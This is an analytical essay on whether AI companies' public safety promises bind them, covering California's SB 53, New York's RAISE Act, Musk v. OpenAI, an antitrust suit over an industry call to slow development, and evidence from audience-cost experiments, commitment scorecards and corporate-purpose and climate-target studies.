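California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, comes closest to a law about vision essays. It prohibits developers of the most powerful models from making a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from those models or how they manage that risk. The ban can cover an essay or an interview because it isn't limited to official documents, and it applies even if nobody bought anything or lost money.

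The law defines catastrophic risk narrowly, as a single incident that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage, through causes such as a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that escapes its developer's control. A false statement about job losses would not be covered. The law also exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. This exemption would protect an executive who wrote "our models give no useful help to people making biological weapons" if careful tests had missed something, but not if the company's tests showed otherwise.

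SB 53 also requires large developers to publish a safety framework, follow it, and not mislead the public about whether they are complying. If Amodei moved a promise from an essay into Anthropic's framework, the state could enforce it. But each company writes its own framework and can change it, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. This gives companies an incentive to keep their frameworks vague.

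Only the state's attorney general can enforce these rules, and the maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. Rijo puts Anthropic's third-quarter revenue at $17.0 billion, or about $1 million every eight minutes. A single fine would not deter a company that size, and the publicity would probably hurt it more. The law is too new to have a leading case.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks, as California's law does. Penalties are up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The version the legislature first passed barred large developers from knowingly making false or materially misleading statements in or about the documents it required. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after legislators agreed to bring it closer to California's law.

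### Contracts and charities

A public promise is not usually a contract, because a contract needs an offer definite enough for someone to accept and something given in return. In Leonard v. PepsiCo (1999), a man tried to claim a fighter jet that a television commercial had jokingly shown as a prize for 7 million Pepsi points. A federal court in New York ruled that no reasonable person would have taken the commercial for an offer.

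A company's promise to the public can be legally binding when it is specific and readers can act on it. In the English case Carlill v. Carbolic Smoke Ball Company (1893), the company had advertised £100 for anyone who caught influenza after using its product as directed. It had also deposited £1,000 in a bank to show its sincerity, and the judges treated the deposit as evidence that it meant what it had promised. In terms of signalling theory, the deposit helped make the advertisement a commitment. None of the five essays tested earlier offers readers a definite benefit in return for doing something.

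Courts sometimes enforce charitable pledges on weaker grounds than other promises. In 1927 New York's highest court made the estate of Mary Yates Johnston pay the balance of a $5,000 pledge to Allegheny College, because the college had taken on a duty to name a fund after her when it accepted part of the money. The Anthropic founders' pledge doesn't name a charity that could bring such a claim, and the S-1 describes the pledge as revocable, which makes a claim even less likely to succeed.

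A company can put its mission into its legal structure, but even this gives the public little power. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a public benefit corporation, whose directors must balance shareholders' profits against a stated purpose, the responsible development of advanced AI "for the long-term benefit of humanity". Under Delaware law, the public can't sue to enforce this duty, but shareholders can if together they own at least 2 per cent of the company or, once it is listed, at least $2 million worth of shares if that is less. For a company of Anthropic's size, $2 million is far less than 2 per cent, so listing lets many more shareholders bring a case. They would still find it hard to win, because courts defer to directors who make an informed and disinterested decision that a sensible person could approve.

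#### Musk v. OpenAI

Charities are different because donors give money for a purpose. OpenAI began in 2015 as a non-profit, and its founding certificate stated that it was not organised for anyone's private gain. Musk, a co-founder who gave it about $38 million, argued that OpenAI and Altman had betrayed that purpose by building a business. In March 2025, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers called his chances on the charitable-trust claim a toss-up and refused to block OpenAI's restructuring before trial.

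A jury rejected Musk's $150 billion suit against OpenAI in May 2026 (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*). The verdict leaves open whether founding statements can legally bind a company, because jury verdicts set no precedent and OpenAI had also argued that Musk sued too late, which would defeat his claim whatever the statements meant. Only an appeals court ruling could settle the question for later cases.

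State attorneys general, who supervise charities, achieved more than Musk did. Before OpenAI restructured in October 2025, the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who could have challenged the plan, obtained conditions in return for not objecting. One condition requires directors to consider only the mission, not shareholders' profits, when deciding safety and security questions. The founding statements gained legal force here because OpenAI needed the cooperation of officials who could enforce its charitable purpose.

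### The antitrust suit over a call to slow down

In the cases above, companies were punished for false statements or broken promises. On 18 September 2026, four subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google, alleging that the companies had illegally agreed to do what they had publicly said they would do. In an essay on 12 September, Amodei had urged the industry to cooperate on slowing development, and Altman, Musk and Hassabis publicly agreed the same day. The plaintiffs call this a deal among competitors to give customers less progress for their money (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*).

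The plaintiffs in an antitrust suit, who seek to represent paying subscribers across the country, accuse AI companies of "publicly agreeing" to slow down, according to Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'*. Competitors who make illegal agreements usually try to hide them. The plaintiffs don't object to a company slowing down on its own. They also cite the petition that AI laboratories' employees signed in July, which acknowledged "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow".

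#### Was there an agreement?

Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Private plaintiffs must also show that the agreement harmed them, and can recover three times their losses. In Bell Atlantic v. Twombly (2007), the Supreme Court held that a complaint must contain facts that plausibly suggest the competitors agreed, and that similar behaviour alone is not enough.

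Public statements can supply some of those facts. Passengers accused four large US airlines of conspiring to limit the number of seats, partly by praising "capacity discipline" in public, and in 2016 a federal judge let their case go ahead. But the passengers could also point to actual limits on capacity, which airlines control. Endorsing an essay is weaker evidence, because Altman could welcome the idea of slowing down without promising Amodei that OpenAI would train its next model more slowly.

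Amodei asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, and Altman replied that "we do not believe we need to wait for an antitrust exemption". The plaintiffs can read this as willingness to coordinate without permission, but OpenAI can argue that he meant safety work that each company may lawfully do alone.

#### The companies' likely defences

Antitrust law leaves companies little room to defend an agreement to slow down by arguing that it is good for the public. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against an engineers' society that had banned competitive bidding on the grounds that low prices would lead to unsafe buildings. The Court refused to accept that competition itself was dangerous and left that kind of argument to Congress. Courts are more tolerant of competitors who write technical safety standards together, so an agreement on how to test models would be easier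 to defend than one on how quickly to improve them.

A better defence is the right to petition the government. Since a 1961 case in which railroads campaigned for laws against their trucking rivals, the Supreme Court has protected joint lobbying even when its purpose is to reduce competition. This doctrine, named Noerr-Pennington after two of the cases, should cover Amodei's request for a waiver and his rivals' support for federal rules. The plaintiffs seem to have anticipated this defence, since they say they don't object to companies asking for regulation or an exemption.

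The protection covers asking for a law, but not restraining trade in the meantime. In 1990 the Supreme Court ruled against lawyers in Washington, DC, who had jointly refused to take poor defendants' cases until the city raised their fees. The boycott was illegal even though the lawyers wanted legislation. If the AI companies had agreed to slow down until Congress acted, the same reasoning could apply to them.

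The subscribers also have to show that they lost something. They would need evidence that the companies slowed down because of an agreement and that this made the subscriptions worth less. The suit looks weak if it rests only on an essay and some approving replies, but documents showing that the companies agreed on dates or limits would make it much stronger.

The case is at an early stage, and the nationwide class is only proposed. A waiver looks unlikely to protect the companies soon. Senator Josh Hawley said there was "no world" in which he would support one, and President Trump rejected the calls for regulation. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) called the request for an exemption a ruse.

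### How liability can discourage candour

Legal risk can turn cheap talk into a costly signal. Suppose a company gains 10 units if people believe a specific safety claim it makes. A careful company has checked the claim and has a 2 per cent chance of being wrong, while a careless company has a 30 per cent chance. If a false claim costs 50 units in fines and damages, the expected cost is 1 unit for the careful company and 15 for the careless one. Only the careful company gains by making the claim, so readers can believe it.

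But people also sue over true statements, and defending a case is expensive even if the company wins. If any specific claim adds an average of 10 units in legal costs, the careful company's total rises to 11 and it stays silent too, so readers never see a statement that was probably true.

The law also gives companies reasons to stay silent or vague. In Macquarie Infrastructure v. Moab Partners (2024), the Supreme Court held that investors can't sue under Rule 10b-5(b) over a pure omission, only over one that makes something else the company said misleading. An executive who never mentions a safety test therefore often faces less legal risk than one who describes it incompletely. Similarly, saying "we found three failures and fixed two" invites questions about the unfixed failure, while saying "we take safety seriously" carries almost no legal risk.

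Antitrust law creates an especially awkward incentive. A company that promises to slow down alone could fall far behind in a race. Promising to slow down if its rivals do would be less risky commercially and might achieve more, but it looks more like an invitation to form a cartel. In 2006 the FTC acted against Valassis, a printer of newspaper coupon inserts, after its chief executive used a call with investors to propose, in effect, that its main rival stop competing on price. The FTC didn't need to show that the rival had accepted. Anthropic's condition that the rest of the industry join in any pacing is reasonable for a company in a race, but a lawyer might advise against putting it in writing.

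Speaking frankly can also bring political trouble. Stanciuc reports that Anthropic's prospectus listed "statements by our executives" among the things that have drawn criticism from powerful politicians. The company warned that it could face investigations, selective enforcement, and worse treatment in government contracts and staff visas, but said it expects to keep speaking out. That makes its advocacy somewhat more credible, because a company that cared only about profit would have a reason to stay quiet.

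Lawmakers can preserve more of the useful deterrent by protecting honest mistakes. California attempts this by exempting reasonable statements made in good faith. If the exemption cut the careful company's legal costs in the example from 10 units to 4, its total costs would fall to 5 and it would speak again. The same 6-unit cut would leave the careless company's total at 19, so it would stay silent.

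## What has it cost AI companies to break or keep a public promise?

Courts rarely enforce promises made in essays, so the pressure to keep them has to come mostly from people who would think less of a company that broke them. That pressure has been weak in the AI industry so far. In the cases below, Anthropic received the heaviest penalty, for keeping two of its rules when the Pentagon wanted them dropped.

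### What survey experiments found

Political scientists have measured audience costs by asking people to judge hypothetical presidents. *Domestic Audience Costs in International Relations* (Tomz, 2007) reported the first direct test. In it, 1,127 American adults read about a country that invaded its neighbour and won. Half read that the US president stayed out, and half read that the president threatened to intervene and then did nothing. In the first group, 33 per cent disapproved of how the president handled the situation, compared with 49 per cent in the second, so the empty threat raised disapproval by 16 percentage points.

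Politicians seem to expect voters to disapprove of empty threats. Tomz (2009), in *The Foundations of Domestic Audience Costs*, reports that 47 British members of parliament read versions of a story about a prime minister. Of those who read that the prime minister made an empty threat, 59 per cent thought most voters would disapprove, compared with 15 per cent of those who read that the prime minister stayed out of the conflict.

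Tomz used invented scenarios because real cases are misleading. Leaders who expect voters to punish a bluff avoid bluffing, so history contains few punished bluffs even if the punishment would be severe. Similarly, companies keep, or never make, the promises that would hurt them most to break, so breaking the ones we can study probably hurt them less than breaking an average promise would.

Levy and colleagues (2015) ran a version of the experiment on 2,226 people with two new variations. Some people read about a president who promised to stay out and then sent troops. Some read that the president had changed course after receiving new information, and that military experts agreed. The table shows the percentage who approved of the president.

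| How the story ended | President did as announced | President changed course | President changed course after new information |
|---|---|---|---|
| No troops sent | 51 | 29 | 65 |
| Troops sent | 53 | 41 | 51 |

The president lost 22 points for making an empty threat and 12 for breaking a promise to stay out. New information erased almost all of the 12-point loss and turned the 22-point loss into a gain.

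Both results are discouraging for anyone who hopes that reputation will hold AI companies to their word. Their safety pledges are mostly promises of restraint, such as not building weapons or not training a model until safeguards are ready. Breaking one resembles sending troops after promising to stay out, for which the evidence of punishment is weaker. In a 2021 repeat of the experiment, described in *Backing Out but Backing In Audience Costs?* (2022), people punished the empty threat but not the broken promise to stay out. Companies also usually have new information to cite. (The people in the survey learned as part of the story that the information existed. Readers of a company's blog post have to take its word for it.)

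Critics doubt that these costs matter much even for presidents. Snyder and Borghard (2011), in *The Cost of Empty Threats*, found hardly any such costs in international crises since 1945. Leaders usually kept their threats vague enough to back out of, and the public cared more about whether it liked the policy than whether the policy matched an earlier speech. No public that opposed fighting punished its leader for failing to carry out a threat. Chaudoin (2012), in *Promises or Policies?*, likewise found in an experiment that people who already had a view on the policy reacted little to inconsistency.

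The critics' point probably applies to companies better than the 16-point figure does, since approval ratings have no obvious equivalent in revenue. A shareholder who never wanted a company to slow down has no reason to punish it for dropping a promise to do so, but a safety researcher who joined because of that promise has a strong reason to.

### The scorecards

The most systematic check of AI companies' promises is *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025), which covers the eight voluntary commitments that 16 companies made, most of them in 2023. The team turned the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company has a programme to detect insider threats, and looked for answers in what each company had published about itself by the end of 2024. Two researchers scored every company separately and agreed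 on 76 per cent of the scores. The whole team settled the rest.

The companies scored 53 per cent on average. OpenAI scored highest, with 83 per cent, and Apple lowest, with 13. The companies did worst on protecting their model weights from theft, where the average was 17 per cent and eleven companies scored zero. They averaged 34 per cent on rewarding outsiders who report flaws. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they shared private information about risks with the government.

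These scores measure disclosure as much as conduct. A zero can mean that a company did nothing or that it acted without saying so, and companies often have good reason to keep security measures private. Some scores were also generous. Meta's partnerships with child-safety groups earned it the point for protecting children, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse. The highest average, 92 per cent for labelling AI-generated pictures and sound, includes companies that make neither. The average for the eight that make either was 84 per cent.

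The commitments came with no penalties, and the White House set up no way to monitor them. In a second round of promises, at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, twenty companies agreed to publish a framework for managing severe risks, so anyone could check whether they had. Eight of them had not done so, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025).

The frameworks that did appear often promise little. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored twelve of them against 65 criteria drawn from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic's scored highest, at 34 per cent, and the median was 18 per cent. The standard is severe for a young industry, but a company that matched its best-scoring peer on every criterion would have scored 54 per cent. Many companies attached phrases like "may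 consider" to drastic steps such as pausing development, so an outsider could never show that they had broken these commitments. Stelling and colleagues also found that some commitments became weaker between versions without a clear explanation.

The most demanding promise AI companies have made is to pause on their own if their models become too dangerous. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) concluded that by the summer of 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped this promise too. The institute campaigns for tighter limits on AI, so it is not neutral about pausing. If it is right, a customer who wanted to punish one of these four companies could not do so by switching to another.

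### Four promises that changed

| Company and date | Promise | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, July 2023 | "20% of the compute we've secured to date" for research on controlling superintelligence, over four years | The research team reportedly never received it, and OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024 |
| Google, June 2018 | No AI for weapons whose main purpose is to injure people | Google removed the clause in February 2025 |
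| Meta, July 2024 | "committed to open source AI" | Meta kept a leading model closed in 2026, then released an open one that August |
| Anthropic, September 2023 | To pause training if its safety measures fell behind | Anthropic withdrew the promise in February 2026 |

#### OpenAI's computing power

OpenAI's pledge specified an amount and a period, but outsiders could not see how the company divided its chips. The pledge was also smaller than it sounded, because the words "to date" fixed the amount at its 2023 level. If OpenAI's computing power doubled every year, a fifth of the 2023 total would be 2.5 per cent of the 2026 total.

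The research team never received the promised computing power, according to half a dozen people cited in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024). Quartz also reported that OpenAI's leaders repeatedly turned down the team's requests for chips. These accounts come from unnamed sources. OpenAI never announced a change to the promise, so it gave no reason for one.

The visible loss was staff. Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, who led the team, resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI folded the team into its other research (Goldman, 2024). Leike said publicly that the company had given the team too few resources and too little say, and that the disagreement had reached a "breaking point" (Palazzolo, in *What Altman Will Do to Make OpenAI Live Up to Its Name*). Altman thanked Leike and agreed that OpenAI had more to do. Within two weeks Leike had joined Anthropic. By August nearly half of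 OpenAI's AGI safety staff had left, according to a former researcher quoted in Fortune's *Exodus at OpenAI* (2024).

Investors did not seem to mind. In October 2024 they valued OpenAI at $157 billion, up from $86 billion early that year.

#### Google's weapons clause

Google made the promise largely because of pressure from its staff. In 2018 thousands of them protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon contract to analyse drone footage with AI, and about a dozen resigned. Google decided not to renew the contract, and its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, published principles that ruled out weapons.

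When Google rewrote the principles on 4 February 2025, Hassabis and a colleague, James Manyika, justified the change by citing global competition. They wrote that democracies should lead in AI and that companies should work with governments that share their values. Alphabet's shares fell about 7 per cent the next day, but the company had just reported disappointing cloud revenue and plans for very heavy spending, which explain the fall better than the new principles do.

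Some employees objected again. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that about 300 of DeepMind's London staff were trying to join a union, partly over military work, and that a few had left. Google did not back down this time. Five months after dropping the clause, it won a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million, as did OpenAI, Anthropic and Elon Musk's xAI.

Employees probably had less leverage than in 2018. Google had fired about 50 people in 2024 after protests over its work for the Israeli government, and a researcher who wanted to avoid defence work had fewer employers to choose from. The Future of Life Institute lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta among the companies that moved between 2024 and 2026 from banning military uses to seeking defence partnerships.

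#### Meta and open models

Whether Zuckerberg broke a promise is debatable. In his 2024 essay, he committed Meta to open source in general but did not say that every future model would be open. In an interview three months earlier, he had said that Meta would stop if a model became too dangerous to release. In the 2025 letter's line about being careful, he gave safety as the reason for holding back. In April 2026, Meta launched Muse Spark, the first model from its new superintelligence lab, without releasing the weights.

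It is hard to find anyone who punished Meta for this. Its shares rose about 11 per cent the day after the 2025 letter, because of strong earnings. Developers who had built products on Meta's earlier models could keep using the copies they had downloaded, but they lost the assurance that the next model would be open too. Meta's later return to openness may be partly an attempt to win them back.

#### Anthropic's promise to pause

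Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy set out the safeguards the company would need before its models reached each new level of danger. If the safeguards weren't ready, Anthropic would "temporarily pause training of more powerful models", as quoted by PC Gamer. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* describes this as a commitment to pause both development and deployment.

Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for withdrawing the promise. First, it could not determine from its tests whether a model had crossed a dangerous threshold. Its models had enough biological knowledge to pass most quick tests, a longer laboratory trial was inconclusive, and stronger models were available by the time the trial ended. Second, the US government had turned against regulation. Third, one company could not meet the strictest requirements alone. As an example, Anthropic cited a report in which the research organisation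 RAND judged that protecting model weights from the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible".

An executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor.

The *Responsible Scaling Policy* (Anthropic, 2026) now separates what the company will do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It requires Anthropic to publish a report on its models' risks every three to six months, with outside review in some cases. Anthropic must also list safety goals, which it calls "nonbinding but publicly-declared" and intends to grade itself on. By the end of May, the company had revised the policy three more times.

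There is a good defence of Anthropic's decision to withdraw its promise. A company that cannot keep a promise can break it quietly, reinterpret it until it is easy to keep, or withdraw it. Outsiders spent ten months believing in OpenAI's promise of a fifth of its computing power while the company, by Kahn's account, was quietly breaking it. Anthropic could easily have reinterpreted its promise, because it had not yet defined its highest safety levels. It said it had considered defining them so that compliance would be simple, but had decided that this would undermine the policy's spirit. Withdrawing the promise before reaching those levels at least let staff, customers and governments adjust.

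The objection is that Anthropic already knew in 2023 that it had rivals, and its original policy allowed it to loosen the rules only in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state racing towards catastrophe. The company benefited from its promise for two and a half years, then gave it up as keeping it began to look like a disadvantage. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute called such changes a "moving goalpost".

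I think both arguments are right. Anthropic handled the reversal about as honestly as a company can, but readers should still assume its next unilateral promise may lapse if rivals don't follow.

Any harm to Anthropic is again hard to see. The institute urged it to restore the pledge but still gave it the highest grade of any company, a C+. Anthropic's value also rose steeply before its share offering in November. Mrinank Sharma, a prominent safety researcher, left on 9 February, writing that it was hard to let values govern actions, but this was two weeks before the new policy, and Sharma did not mention the pledge. No departures like those from OpenAI seem to have followed the change.

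### Anthropic's refusal of the Pentagon's terms

On 24 February 2026, the day the new policy came out, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Amodei until the end of the week to drop another set of restrictions. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for "all lawful purposes", but Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reports that Anthropic insisted on two exceptions, mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. Amodei refused to drop them.

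President Trump then told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth declared the company a risk to the military's supply chain. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon the same evening and said the agreement contained similar limits.

Anthropic lost a contract worth up to $200 million and its position as the only AI company cleared for confidential military use, according to DW. The contract was small compared with its revenue. The supply-chain risk label was more dangerous because it could also drive away defence contractors and other customers who wanted to stay on good terms with the government. Anthropic's finance chief told the court that the company could lose billions of dollars in 2026. A company that is suing has a reason to exaggerate its losses, but in April a federal appeals court in Washington, DC, accepted that Anthropic would probably "suffer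 some irreparable harm", even as it refused to suspend one version of the label (Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026)).

Anthropic did better in California, where Judge Rita Lin temporarily blocked the government's measures in March and ruled against the Pentagon on 27 August. According to Michigan Public's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026), she found that neither the Constitution nor the statute allowed the government to impose "sweeping penalties" based mainly on the company's criticism. She also thought the government's own conduct undercut its case. Other agencies were still using Anthropic's models, TechSpot noted, and the military had used Claude in the war with Iran.

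Anthropic's court win did not bring back its Pentagon business. The ruling did not require the Pentagon to buy anything, and by June the department had already replaced about two thirds of Anthropic's technology, according to MeriTalk. A week after the ruling, a senior official insisted that the company was still a designated supply chain risk (Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling*). A separate case dealt with the second version of the label.

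The refusal also had benefits for Anthropic. Claude went to the top of Apple's US chart of free apps within a day or so of the break, and hundreds of employees at Google and OpenAI signed a letter backing Anthropic's two limits. Anthropic may also have expected the Pentagon to give way, or its own staff to revolt if it accepted. But Hegseth had threatened the penalty in advance, so Anthropic knew that refusing might be very expensive, and a company that cared only about revenue would probably have signed. The refusal is therefore much stronger evidence than any of the essays.

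However, this evidence supports only a fairly narrow conclusion. Anthropic was willing to help the military in most other ways, and reviewers for the Future of Life Institute criticised its "questionable military engagements", including a reported link to an air strike on an Iranian school. Amodei said he did not know what part Claude had played, and that such a use would not have crossed the company's red lines because a human made the final decision.

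The refusal also seems inconsistent with the change of policy in the same week. Anthropic argued that pausing alone would achieve little while rivals carried on, but refusing the Pentagon alone did not keep AI out of the Pentagon either, since OpenAI stepped in within hours. Anthropic may have treated the two cases differently because the military limits concern what it takes part in, which it can control, while a pause is meant to prevent a disaster that any company might cause. It may also have done so because a pause would have cost far more. A reader can't tell from these two decisions how much each reason mattered.

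### Who made the companies pay?

The clearest consequence for a company that broke a promise was losing staff. By the former researcher's count, OpenAI's AGI safety staff fell from about 30 to 16 in a year. That is far more than normal turnover, which at an assumed 15 per cent a year would be four or five people in a group that size.

Not all of these people left because of the missing chips. Sutskever had voted to dismiss Altman six months earlier and went on to found a company. Others had broader worries about how OpenAI would handle AGI. Daniel Kokotajlo, the researcher who gave Fortune the count, had lost confidence that it would behave responsibly. Kokotajlo refused to sign an agreement not to criticise OpenAI, believing that this would forfeit shares worth about 85 per cent of the family's wealth, which makes that account more credible than an ordinary complaint. (OpenAI later dropped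 the condition and let former employees keep their shares.)

The resignations apparently did not change the decision that Leike had complained about. OpenAI did not re-form the team, though within two weeks it set up a board safety committee that included Altman. The basic weakness of resignations as a penalty is that they hurt a company only as much as it values the people who leave. A careless company might hardly miss safety researchers whose loss would put a careful one in serious trouble, and it would have fewer internal critics the next time. Staff can also use their power against safety, or at least in spite of it, as when most of OpenAI's employees helped force Altman's return.

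Employees seem to raise the chance that a broken promise is detected (q in the earlier pledge example) more than they raise the penalty for breaking it. Without Leike's public explanation and Kahn's sources, nobody outside OpenAI would have known that the company had not delivered the promised 20 per cent. Embedded evaluators could provide some of the same information without having to resign.

Customers reacted visibly only to the Pentagon dispute, when they rewarded Anthropic for holding firm. Reacting was easy because mass surveillance is simple to understand and switching apps takes little effort. Few people check for changes in a company's safety policy when choosing a chatbot. Investors gave no clear sign of punishing any of the four reversals, and may have welcomed some of them. This pattern fits research cited by Stelling and colleagues suggesting that companies respond to public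 criticism mainly when it affects hiring or their relations with regulators.

This suggests that the pledge example assumed too large a penalty for most safety promises. The real penalty may be so small that better detection alone would not deter a careless company. That may be too pessimistic, since the four promises don't include any that were too damaging to break.

Only government imposed a large and deliberate penalty, and it did so because Anthropic refused to abandon its limits. Washington Technology's *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’* (2026) described the designation as hindering Anthropic's ability to work with government clients and compete. Other companies that publish a precise limit on military use now have to consider what keeping it might cost, whereas a promise to use AI "responsibly" rules out almost no contracts.

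## Did vision statements in other industries predict what the companies did?

Vision statements predicted what companies did when the companies stood to profit from following them. Promises to put other people's interests ahead of profit were kept less often. AI companies have been making public promises for little more than a decade, and few of those promises have come due, so older industries provide useful evidence. This evidence comes from several large studies, which measure conduct crudely, and from case histories, which reveal more about motives but may not be typical.

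### The Business Roundtable's new purpose

In August 2019 the leaders of 181 large companies signed a statement on the purpose of a corporation. Their association, the Business Roundtable, had maintained since 1997 that companies exist mainly to serve shareholders. The new statement committed the signatories to "deliver value" to customers, employees, suppliers and communities as well. Like a vision essay, it was signed, high-minded and free to make, and it set no dates. Fortune (2021) recalled that Reuters had called the statement a "bombshell", while the economist Luigi Zingales had called it "a marketing ploy with no real bite".

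In *Was the Business Roundtable Statement on Corporate Purpose Mostly for Show?*, Harvard legal scholars Bebchuk and Tallarita (2020) contacted 173 of the companies that had signed the statement and asked who had approved the decision. Of the 48 that gave a clear answer, 47 named the chief executive and one named the board. Boards normally vote on major changes, so Bebchuk and Tallarita concluded that the chief executives had not expected signing to change much.

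Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *BRT Statement of Corporate Purpose* (2020) disputed that inference. Chief executives may have skipped the board because they thought their companies already treated everyone well and so had nothing to ask it for. Two of the companies that replied said roughly this. But if that was the usual reason, the signatories were praising their past conduct rather than promising to improve it.

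Bebchuk and Tallarita (2022), in *Will Corporations Deliver Value to All Stakeholders?*, collected more than 600 documents from 128 listed American companies that signed the Business Roundtable statement, and compared the companies' rules before the statement with those in force two years later. Of these companies, 105 updated their governance guidelines. Nine changed the wording about the company's purpose, and 57 kept wording that named shareholders as the only group directors should serve. Apple updated its guidelines on the first anniversary of the statement and kept its sentence about shareholders' long-term interests. Shareholders at 26 of the companies submitted proposals about carrying out the statement, and all 26 companies opposed them. Board Agenda's *Business Roundtable stakeholder statement mostly for show says study* (2021) reported that Bebchuk and Tallarita could classify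 only two companies, Cummins and International Paper, as committed to all stakeholders, and both already were before 2019.

This study had no comparison group and examined documents, not behaviour. *More Myths from Lucian Bebchuk* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2021) objected that large companies were changing how they operated, whatever was in their guidelines.

#### Did the signatories behave better?

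*Do Socially Responsible Firms Walk the Talk?* (Raghunandan and Rajgopal, 2023) compared 141 listed signatories with 3,961 other listed companies. It weighted the other companies so that, as a group, they resembled the signatories in size, profitability, growth and other financial measures. Its main measure of conduct was whether a company had received a federal penalty, most often over workplace safety, pay or pollution.

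Signatories were 21 percentage points more likely than their peers to have a violation in a given year. The gap was 14 points for labour law and 11 for environmental law. About 54 per cent of companies in the weighted sample had a violation in a given year, so the rates were probably close to 65 per cent for signatories and 44 per cent for their peers. Signatories' carbon emissions were no lower than their peers' and were higher on some measures, and they spent more on lobbying. Signatories did not improve on any of these measures relative to their peers after 2019.

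Regulators may inspect famous companies more often, which would exaggerate the difference in violations but would not easily explain the lack of improvement. But the follow-up was short and overlapped with the pandemic, so it could have missed slower changes.

Dammann and Lawrence (2024), in *CEOs' Endorsements of Stakeholder Values*, came to the opposite conclusion. They regard signing as a costly signal because a signatory who later mistreats workers risks public shaming, and a chief executive who never shared the values is more likely to face it. In environmental, social and governance (ESG) ratings, signatories scored higher than other companies on employees, communities, human rights and emissions in both 2019 and 2021. Signing also predicted rising scores for the treatment of communities and, less reliably, of employees, but it didn't predict improvement on the environment. After Russia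 invaded Ukraine in 2022, signatories were just under 2 percentage points more likely to leave Russia. That difference is small, and many of the 4,000 or more companies compared presumably had no business there.

The two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Raghunandan and Rajgopal also found that signatories had better ESG ratings, but they cite evidence that these ratings are more closely related to how much a company discloses than to how it behaves. If that is right, signing predicted what companies would report about themselves but not whether they would obey the law. Dammann and Lawrence reply that investors who choose shares by these ratings still learn something useful from a company's signing. That is true, but the signing doesn't help an employee judge whether the workplace is safe.

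### Advertised values and the view from inside

For *The value of corporate culture*, Guiso, Sapienza and Zingales (2015) read the websites of the companies in the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, and found that 85 per cent had a section on values or culture. Innovation appeared on 80 per cent of the sites, and integrity and respect on 70 per cent. Guiso and colleagues wrote that values are easy to claim, "so everybody does". Neither the values a company listed nor how prominently it listed them was related to its performance.

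They then used surveys of employees at more than 1,000 American companies, which included two questions about whether managers were honest and kept their word. Companies where staff rated managers' integrity higher were more productive and profitable, and had better relations with their workers. The links were modest, and a company one standard deviation higher on integrity was only 0.09 standard deviations higher on profitability. A company's success might also lead staff to rate their managers higher, but the pattern held when the researchers tried to remove this effect by controlling for answers to unrelated questions, such as whether the workplace was physically safe.

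A company can perform well without keeping its promises, so this is indirect evidence about vision essays. An earlier draft, *The Value of Corporate Values* (2011), is more relevant. It reported that the values on companies' websites were unrelated to those their employees, or even their managers, held. Someone would probably learn more about an AI company's values from an anonymous staff survey than from its chief executive's essay.

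Guiso and colleagues also found that staff at listed companies rated their managers' integrity about a fifth of a standard deviation lower than staff at similar private companies did. But venture-backed companies showed no drop after going public. That is mildly reassuring about Anthropic, which had venture capital backers before its own listing.

### What became of climate targets

Corporate climate targets usually name a quantity and a year, so they are much firmer than the Roundtable's statement and do well on the six-point test. Xiaoyan Jiang, Shawn Kim and Shirley Lu studied 1,041 companies whose emissions targets were due in 2020, and published the results in Nature Climate Change in 2025.

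| Outcome | Companies | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Met the target | 633 | 61% |
| Missed it | 88 | 8% |
| Stopped reporting on it | 320 | 31% |

The success rate is 61 per cent if every company that stopped reporting on its target failed, and 88 per cent if those companies did as well as the others. The first assumption is probably closer to the truth, since a company that has met its target has good reason to announce it.

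Even 61 per cent is a much better record than sceptics of corporate promises might expect. But the figure is inflated, because companies can set themselves easy targets and because the lockdowns of 2020 cut emissions at many companies just as the targets came due.

Jiang, Kim and Lu also found that companies that missed their targets had no significant fall in share price, no worse press coverage, no lower environmental ratings and no more environmental proposals from shareholders. Yet their press coverage and ratings had improved when they announced the targets. In the terms of the earlier pledge example, companies benefited from being believed, and the expected penalty for failing was close to zero. Under those conditions even a careless company should always make a promise, so announcing a target is weak evidence that a company means it.

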